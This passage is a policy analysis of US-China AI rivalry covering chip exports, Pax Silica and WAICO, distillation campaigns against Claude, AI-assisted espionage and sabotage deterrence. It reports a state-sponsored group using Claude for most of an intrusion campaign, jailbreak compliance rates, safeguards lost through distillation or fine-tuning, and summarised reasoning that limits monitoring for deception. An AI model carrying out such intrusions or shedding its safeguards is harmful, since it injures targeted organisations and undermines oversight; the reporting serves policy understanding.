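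Most of these Chinese models run on American chips once they leave China. Companies called inference providers rent data-centre capacity, load downloaded models onto the chips and charge customers for the answers. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) identifies at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Some developers also earn money when other companies serve their models. Moonshot, another Chinese company, lets anyone download its Kimi K3 model, but a business that serves it to customers and has more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms.

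The November 2026 chip rule restricts computing for Chinese companies, so it appears not to cover a Kenyan provider that serves a Chinese model to Kenyan customers. Each American chip that goes abroad therefore adds to the capacity available for Chinese models, which conflicts with the US administration's goal of having the world use American models.

Saudi Arabia has accepted both American and Chinese offers. In September 2026 Humain unveiled a platform built on an open Chinese model, while keeping its deal with Nvidia. The Korea Times doesn't identify the chips that run the platform, but Humain's main announced suppliers are all American. The Saudis broke no promise, since Washington had asked them to protect the chips and had apparently not asked which models would run on them.

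### Who has legal reach over foreign data centres

A government usually has legal authority over data centres on its territory. It can also make demands of its own companies when they operate abroad. For example, the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, can require an American cloud company to give US authorities a customer's data stored in Germany. China has comparable laws.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimated how far such claims could extend by searching public sources for data centre projects in every country except the United States. The search found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value because they tended to be the largest. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, accounting for 5% of the total value,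 and most of that value was inside China.

About 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, by one industry estimate. American companies also run projects that account for 48% of data centre investment elsewhere. If investment is a fair measure of computing capacity, American law could reach about 76% of the world total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This assumes that American companies run none of the projects with no known operator, which make up 36% of investment outside the United States. If they ran all of them, the figure would be about 93%. The true share could also be below 76%, because public sources cover Chinese data centres poorly. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements.

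A legal claim matters only to the extent that a government can enforce it. The host country might forbid the operator to comply, and in a serious dispute it could take over the building. Ordinarily, though, a government that hires an American company to run its "sovereign" data centre lacks sole authority over the servers, even though they are in its own country. Few governments could avoid American influence by hiring a non-American operator, either. In every AI project whose chips Richardson and colleagues could identify, at least some of the chips were American designs.

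Chinese operators were concentrated in a few countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. All four are also among the top recipients of Chinese AI finance, according to AidData, so loans and operating contracts seem to go to the same countries. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both governments have recently gathered their partners into groups. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica with seven signatories to secure the supply of everything AI hardware needs, from minerals and energy to finished chips. According to Evertiq's *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026), one stated aim is to reduce "coercive dependencies". In practice, this mainly means dependence on China. By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including Japan,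 South Korea, India, Britain, the Netherlands and the European Union.

Signing the Pax Silica declaration commits a government to very little. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* calls it an expression of serious intent, without the force of a treaty. Members can join shared investment projects, and the Philippines is planning an industrial zone under the Pax Silica name. The group also plans to speed members' shipments through Panama under a scheme called Pax Pass, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

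On 15 November 2026, a day before the new chip rule, the United States and nine other participants signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technologies. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it. The signatories agreed to set up working groups and affirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their own rules against unwanted access to these technologies. No EU government signed, although the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines China most wants. More countries are evidently willing to join a group on AI supply chains than to promise help in policing them.

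China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a more formal body. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Iran, and 13 are in Africa.

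Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match members that need technology with members that can supply it, help train people, encourage open-source work and align national rules. Its Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves. Members can leave with a year's notice.

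The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it, so WAICO could begin work as a very small organisation. Magliveras doubts that many others will ratify quickly, and warns that the organisation's future would be uncertain if they don't. Its main advantage may be that any state can apply. Pax Silica is for countries that Washington trusts, and most of WAICO's members were unlikely to be invited.

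### Washington's demand that partners choose

Pax Silica covers materials and hardware, while WAICO covers training, standards and access to models, so their work barely overlaps. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argued that governments can therefore side with a different power at each layer of the technology.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, hoping for investment, technology and factory jobs. Three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres. It has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Kazakh officials say Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025. These sums are hard to compare because the first is the most that may be spent on one project in the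 future, while the second is one year's investment across all industries.

The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed a broader American statement on AI in June. The draft said that Pax Silica members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Reuters saw the draft in August but could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording might change first. Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble* quotes a Chinese trade scholar who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" through the world market.

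A later public statement was softer than the draft. According to The Korea Times, the department said that a country could not be a trusted partner while "substantively engaging" in projects that advanced a competing vision. The draft would have disqualified Kazakhstan for joining WAICO, whereas under the statement it could argue that it only attends the meetings. Because Washington has not defined "substantively engaging", it can warn other governments against joining WAICO without having to expel Kazakhstan, whose minerals it wants.

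A person familiar with the American position told reporters that the lack of overlap in membership showed most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China's project. That may be partly true, but Japan and Australia were unlikely to join WAICO anyway. The choices of countries less closely aligned with either side will be a better test. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, says it is considering WAICO. Indonesia has joined WAICO, and Mari Pangestu, an economic adviser to its government, says the country should be able to belong to both and choose the best system.

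### What partner countries can bargain with

India got better terms for reactors in the 1950s by letting two suppliers compete, and partner countries can do the same with AI. In an invented example, American chips are worth 10 to a country, and Chinese loans and models together are worth 4. If the country can have both, Washington can charge up to 10 for the chips, in money and concessions. If Washington insists that the country give up the Chinese offer, the most it can charge falls by 4, to 6, because at any higher price the country would do better with China.

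Suppose 3 of the 4 units come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The country can sign an exclusive agreement with the United States, give up the loans and quietly keep using the models. It then loses only 1 unit by signing, and Washington can demand up to 9 in return. The agreement is easier for the country to accept, but it excludes much less than it appears to. Saudi Arabia is in a fairly similar position.

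*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a country's freedom to deal with both great powers depends on what those powers are trying to win. If they treat AI like oil, they will want sales, and a country with money or minerals can deal with both. If they treat it more like a nuclear weapon, they will share it only with countries that have proved useful and trustworthy, and the rest will have to pick a patron or fall behind. The article considered a mixed case the hardest for these countries, with the United States guarding its best technology while China spreads a slightly older version cheaply. That describes 2026 quite well. A country that chooses the cheaper version may regret it if the best models turn out to matter for its security.

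Some countries may also be able to sell a service that neither rival can provide. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argued that South Korea, Singapore and India could act as go-betweens. The United States and China can't easily check each other's claims about their AI systems, so a technically capable third country could test and certify those systems. Both powers would first have to accept the certifier, and Washington's demand that partners choose a side makes that less likely.

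A partner's influence has limits. On 15 November 2026, Singapore signed the American declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, but the chip rule issued the next day gave it no exemption. The Emirates, which had helped in a war and promised far more money than Singapore, got a presumption of approval. Poorer countries with no minerals, bases or sovereign wealth have even less to offer, and for many of them a free Chinese model may be the only good option.

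### Safety and security conditions

American offers come with many security conditions, nearly all meant to keep chips and know-how from China. The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 covered physical security, cybersecurity and checks on customers. The worldwide chip rule of January 2025 would have let countries double their quotas by aligning their export controls and technology security with America's. Washington later loosened its conditions for favoured partners such as the Emirates, then in November 2026 tightened them again for countries it considered likely routes to China.

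Conditions meant to prevent harm from AI itself are much harder to find. Microsoft and G42 promised responsible use of AI but have published only summaries of what that means. The criteria Mondaq describes for adding companies in the Emirates to the approved list are American security and foreign policy interests and the company's record of complying with export rules. They don't include testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents.

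Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has filled the gap. One Pax Silica working group will deal with security and resilience, but the 35-country statement of June 2026 emphasised regulation that supports growth and investment, according to *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (2026), from Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". WAICO's founding agreement lists safe and trustworthy AI among its purposes, but Shkurti Özdemir notes that it sets no binding standards.

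Developers can't enforce conditions on the use of open-weight models. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't see what users do, and anyone with the parameters can remove the safeguards by further training. In September 2025 an American government testing centre reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to one of the competing governments, and newer models may do better, but a country that downloads an open-weight model has to supply its own safeguards.

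The United States could attach safety conditions to the chips it exports. Most Chinese models abroad run on American hardware, so requiring data centres to report serious incidents could cover those models as well as American ones. Some buyers would object and turn to Huawei, as buyers of nuclear reactors once turned to suppliers who asked for fewer inspections. Huawei can't yet supply many of them, so the United States would lose fewer customers by imposing such a condition now than it would once Chinese factories catch up.

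## Espionage, model copying and cyber intrusion, 2024–2026

A developer that is short of chips can save computing power by learning from a rival's work. Reading the rival's papers or hiring its researchers is ordinary competition. Stealing its files, collecting its model's answers through false accounts, and breaking into its computers go beyond that, but they usually don't injure anyone or destroy anything. This makes it hard for the victim's government to decide how strongly to respond.

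### Whether hacking leads to fighting

States rarely answer hacking with force. *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) argues that states have tacitly agreed to compete constantly through hacking while avoiding anything that does as much harm as an armed attack. The idea comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who noticed that enemies can keep to limits in a war without discussing them, or even understanding them in the same way.

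On land, borders keep armed forces apart, so a state usually puts pressure on a rival by threatening force. Computer networks are connected, so rivals are always within each other's reach, and many small operations can add up to a large gain. A state that can gain this way has little reason to risk a war. Threats of military retaliation don't deter these operations much, because bombing a country over stolen files would be disproportionate. War on the Rocks credits the point about retaliation to a later book that Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote with Emily Goldman.

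Fischerkeller and Harknett saw three ways the arrangement could fail. States haven't settled which operations are acceptable, so one may try to get away with very disruptive ones. A victim may misread an operation, or a state that keeps losing may choose to escalate while it is still strong. The third seems the most relevant to AI, because a government that expects the leader to win everything might see the copying of its models as the loss of its lead.

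Others doubt that there is any agreement. The political scientist Jon Lindsay thinks hacking is mostly spying by new means. Spies avoid causing damage because it would expose them, so on this view they hold back only while secrecy is worth more to them than damage. *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest* compares the two views. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that hacking can relieve tension in calm periods but add to it in a crisis, when a government that finds an intruder can't tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. *Cyber Red Flags*, published by interface, describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure networks, as more aggressive than political espionage but still short of armed conflict. NATO says a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause but won't say how severe it would have to be. *The Lawful Losers*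 points out that this vagueness is meant to deter attacks but also leaves room for operations below the threshold.

Past cyber operations mostly support the view that states respond to them with restraint. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they seldom led to escalation. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes. A month later, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the US military attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

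These counts can't rule out a small risk of war from each operation. Even if none of the 272 operations had led to a war, the true risk could be as high as about 1% each (3 ÷ 272, a standard upper estimate for an event that hasn't yet occurred), which would be far too high for something states do every week. States may also have avoided the operations most likely to provoke a war, in which case the record is weak evidence of what would happen if they tried one.

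### Stolen files and hired hackers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Many of the files were about Google's AI chips. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

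To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that a thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it. Ding had applied to a Shanghai government talent programme and promised to help China catch up in computing, but he seems mainly to have wanted to run an AI company. There is no good public evidence that Beijing sponsored his theft.

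Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, divides what a thief could take from an AI company into its trained models and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. The most valuable item is the trained model, which is probably a file of several terabytes. A research insight may fit in one sentence, and researchers take such insights with them when they change jobs. Chip designs are of limited use to anyone without an advanced chip factory. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how it developed its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

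Governments also hire companies to hack for them. In February 2024 someone posted several hundred internal files, including contracts and staff chats, from I-Soon, a Shanghai company. I-Soon's customers included Chinese police forces, the Ministry of State Security and the military. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its employees and two police officers. The prosecutors said the company had worked for at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus and billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

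I-Soon was clearly a proxy, though its known targets were mostly foreign governments, telecoms companies and dissidents rather than AI developers. According to the prosecutors, it sometimes broke in before it had a buyer. A government that buys from such a company may be blamed for operations it never ordered, as Moscow was for Cuba's intervention in Angola. In August 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners linked three other Chinese companies to a worldwide state espionage campaign.

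American agencies spy on Chinese technology companies as well. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into Huawei's network. American officials say the agencies don't pass what they learn to American companies to help them compete.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

A developer can distill another model by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers, without breaking into any computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models this way without permission, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model, Claude, in China.

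In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

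Anthropic published much larger numbers in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The daily averages below assume that May to July covers all 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
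| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. The companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but probably not all, so the totals are not counts of training examples.

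This practice also exposed Chinese and Russian secrets to an American company, because the customers thought they were using Chinese models. According to Anthropic, the requests included surveillance footage from a user probably connected to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six companies of copying American models since late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of how these companies develop models. They also said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model left out the cost of data it had obtained by distillation. On the government's role, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this does not mean the government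 directed them.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Beijing had already accused American companies in July of training on Chinese models, Deccan Chronicle reported in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Moonshot told Chinese media that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from a new design, Lin reported in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

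### Telling copying from ordinary use

A single request for a careful analysis of data looks the same whether it comes from a bank or from someone trying to copy a model. Anthropic says it recognises copying when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill.

Judging accounts one at a time would produce many mistakes. Suppose that 5,000 of a company's million accounts belong to copiers, and that its software flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It will flag 4,500 copiers and 9,950 innocent customers, so more than two thirds of those flagged will be innocent. The American agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. This is risky because innocent customers would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing why.

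Elon Musk testified in 2026 that AI companies generally distil one another's models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argued that copyright, patent and trade secret law all fit distillation badly, because the copier receives only what the model gives its users. He thought prosecutors would do better to target the use of false identities and attempts to evade bans. He wrote that the trade secret argument would be stronger if copiers were obtaining hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers, but in July he saw no evidence of this. In September, Anthropic reported that several copiers had obtained some hidden reasoning.

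Some Chinese developers have asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the Americans that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

The large campaigns look like competition by fraudulent means. The companies wanted better products, as their American rivals do, but they opened thousands of accounts under false names. Beijing encourages distillation in general, especially to make low-cost models for factories, but it has published no instruction to copy American models, so there is too little evidence to call these developers proxies.

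### How much the copying helped

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. People familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and Toner thought it was unlikely to be the primary cause. Sokhansanj noted that DeepSeek had some of China's best models, although Anthropic's first count attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has reported about 80 times as many in two weeks. A small number of exchanges can also be useful. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

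American companies' defences against copying are a rough test of how much it matters, since blocking it should slow developers who rely on it. A source told Reuters that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had improved (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). But this account comes from one anonymous source, and new limits on renting chips abroad now threaten to delay the model further. Also in November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it said could match models about three times its size because of a new design.

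### A language model as a tool for spies

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making only a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the victims and the authorities.

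The operation was conventional espionage, but it also let those behind it test what AI could do for them using few resources. Others soon worked the same way. Anthropic said in September 2026 that criminals, political activists and a suspected Russian state group had all used AI to carry out much of their hacking. The Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used an American AI model to steal a complete set of development software for a military drone's AI vision system, and spent several days working out how the system functioned.

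### Slow attribution and cautious responses

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, American officials quickly accused it of copying. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that nobody had shown any evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the accusation either, according to The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI did not make its own accusation until 30 September, and it linked only part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

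Investigators have to connect accounts with false names to a real organisation. Anthropic says it matched technical records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. But several companies may use the same reseller. Some accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

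Outsiders can't check most of this, because the companies hold the records and publishing them would help copiers avoid detection. The accusers also have a stake in the matter. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has cited its findings in arguing for chip controls it already supported. Nvidia, which sells chips to all sides, organised a letter in July with Meta, Microsoft and others that warned against treating legitimate distillation as theft. The number and detail of the accusations make it very likely that large-scale copying took place, but the evidence for the exact totals comes mainly from Anthropic's own statements.

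This kind of uncertainty favours responses that a government can reverse. *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that the White House ordered agencies in June to work with companies against copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its restricted trade list for distillation, although Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for helping the Chinese military. Whether or not Beijing meant the copying as a test of the US response, it learned that eight months of public accusations had led to account bans and warnings but no trade listing for distillation.

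Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) proposes escalating penalties for the Chinese companies involved, from placement on the restricted list to a near-total ban on dealings with them, with published conditions for lifting the penalties. The first step requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens American interests. The article concedes that China could retaliate by withholding rare earths. A negotiated limit would require more than the first step. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out that the two governments would have to agree on what counts as improper copying and how to confirm it.

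### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers. This must be true of the separate software that companies use to screen requests and watch accounts, because someone copying the model this way doesn't receive that software. Companies also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Another model could learn this from examples of refusals, but a developer collecting useful answers will probably discard those examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on harmless examples could weaken refusals that a model had already learned.

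Copying may transfer a model's abilities more easily than its safeguards. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a copied model could gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even from answers with little content on those subjects, because it learned to reason better in general. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, also warns that copied models can have strong abilities but lack safeguards.

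A developer that copies a model can still add its own safeguards. The American test that found a DeepSeek model easy to misuse can't show whether this was because of copying or because DeepSeek had done less safety training. Sokhansanj wants the US government to test whether distillation adds dangerous abilities beyond those of existing open-weight models, which would be more useful than another count of exchanges.

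Safeguards against misuse can also make copying harder. Anthropic reports that Z.AI tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the model's restrictions spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its staff thought were less protected. One company's safeguards therefore achieve less when copiers can switch to a good model with weaker protection.

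### Secrecy and outside inspection

Some defences against copying make a model harder for outsiders to examine. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes it less useful for training a rival model. Safety researchers read the same reasoning for signs that a model is deceiving its users or planning harm, and a summary can leave those signs out. A company could partly solve this by showing the full reasoning to approved inspectors, but independent researchers would still see only the summary.

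Companies can also use fear of theft as an excuse for secrecy. Toner told the Senate that what the public most needs to know about AI risks overlaps very little with what a competitor would want to steal. No one could rebuild a model from the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals a company trains it to pursue, or the company's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient. She suggested that companies publish what is harmless, give the government results that bear on national security, and let auditors see the most sensitive material in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement.

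Inspectors add some risk of leaks, but probably not much. If 200 employees can see a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18.1%. Adding five inspectors with the same chance of leaking it would raise the total to about 18.5%. Most inspections wouldn't require a copy of the trained model, since an inspector can test it on the company's computers.

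Companies find foreign inspectors harder to accept, even from an ally. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release, according to a *Financial Times* report that Chen and Li cite. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were following their government's protectionism. Chen and Li write for Chinese state media, which has an interest in the story, but the British concern doesn't depend on China's view of it. Penalties for copying models could also cut off contact between safety researchers, so Just Security's proposal exempts talks about AI safety with the companies it would punish.

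## Sabotage threats and attacks on data centres, 2025–2026

A state that can break into a rival's computers can sometimes damage the machines those computers control, as well as copy files. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A Belarusian security company discovered the worm in June 2010. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has acknowledged this.

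### What Stuxnet did and did not delay

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm probably got in on USB sticks or contractors' laptops. It looked for the controllers that set the speed of the plant's centrifuges. It ran the motors too fast and later far too slowly, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, probably because of Stuxnet. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay to Iran's programme at 18 months to two years. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka concluded from inspectors' figures that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attack. By then Iran had about twice as many centrifuges as before. A nuclear agreement in 2015 cut the number from about 19,000 to 6,104, taking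 far more out of use than Stuxnet had. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and in June 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iran's enrichment plants.

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with open force. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacks on the websites of dozens of American banks, and American officials suspected Iran of wiping about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. Cyber sabotage therefore seems to have stayed below Iran's threshold for using open force. But a government can't be deterred by a threat it doesn't know about, and Stuxnet worked because the Iranians didn't know about it.

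### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their paper, combines the fears behind the dominance and extinction doctrines, arguing that the first state to build such a system will either overpower its rivals or lose control of it. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects them to do so has less reason to try. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in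 return.

The proposed responses begin with spying on the project and escalate to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the resulting model doesn't work properly. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds more extreme steps, including killing researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States, but describes them as much less likely.

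Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), helps explain why anyone would want such a threat. In the model's nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

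(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Suppose that I is small enough to ignore and D is 100. If the strike has a 50% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 100. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 900. Arsenals that can survive an attack therefore make waiting the better choice, and a state that waits is reasonably safe.

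In the model, the state that loses the AI race is dominated if the winner controls its AI, and ruined along with the winner otherwise. It cannot retaliate afterwards, so both sides have reason to hurry. MAIM is meant to restore a reason to wait by making it likely that a state that hurries will lose its project.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence through threats of sabotage would require clear thresholds that each side can monitor, along with the ability and the will to carry out the threat. AI projects would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and interfere. But developers already have commercial reasons to keep out foreign spies, and each security improvement they make for those reasons weakens the proposed deterrent.

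### Whether rivals can see enough

A government can estimate how many chips a rival has and look for large data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to notice. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points to DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and respond with sabotage, or might miss the breakthrough that mattered. Spying to reassure itself about a rival's progress can also look like spying to steal the rival's technology, and secrets collected for one purpose can be used for the other.

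Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give rivals months or years between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. They also want governments to agree on inspections and other ways of checking each other's data centres. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. This is true, but MAIM gives governments a standing reason to act on what they think they have seen, so a mistake that might otherwise lead to higher spending could lead to an attack.

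Theft might reduce the danger of sabotage, because a state that can copy its rival's best model has less need to destroy it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an advanced American model, which would help it keep up. But China has much less compute, so it might still fall behind with the same model.

### Whether sabotage would work

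Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI projects are vulnerable because their data centres cost billions of dollars and produce too much heat to be hidden easily underground. The supply chains for the chips are also fragile. Wildeford and Delaney answer that developers could rebuild a damaged centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

Suppose a developer spreads a four-month training run evenly over ten data centres that work together efficiently. If an attacker destroys one at the start, the other nine can finish the job in about four and a half months. To double the time, the attacker would have to destroy five and prevent the developer from replacing them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's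 homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Cyberattacks would be less provocative than missiles, but they may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the most advanced developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. If that made them resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, a rival could attack only physically. It might then fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced model was being trained there, and risk nuclear war over the mistake. The less severe forms of sabotage are supposed to give both sides time to negotiate, so deterrence through threats of sabotage would be much more dangerous without them.

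Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do in small, scattered facilities what now takes a huge data centre. But they don't reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and even a few years' delay might help researchers learn to control advanced AI. They could not determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race was riskier.

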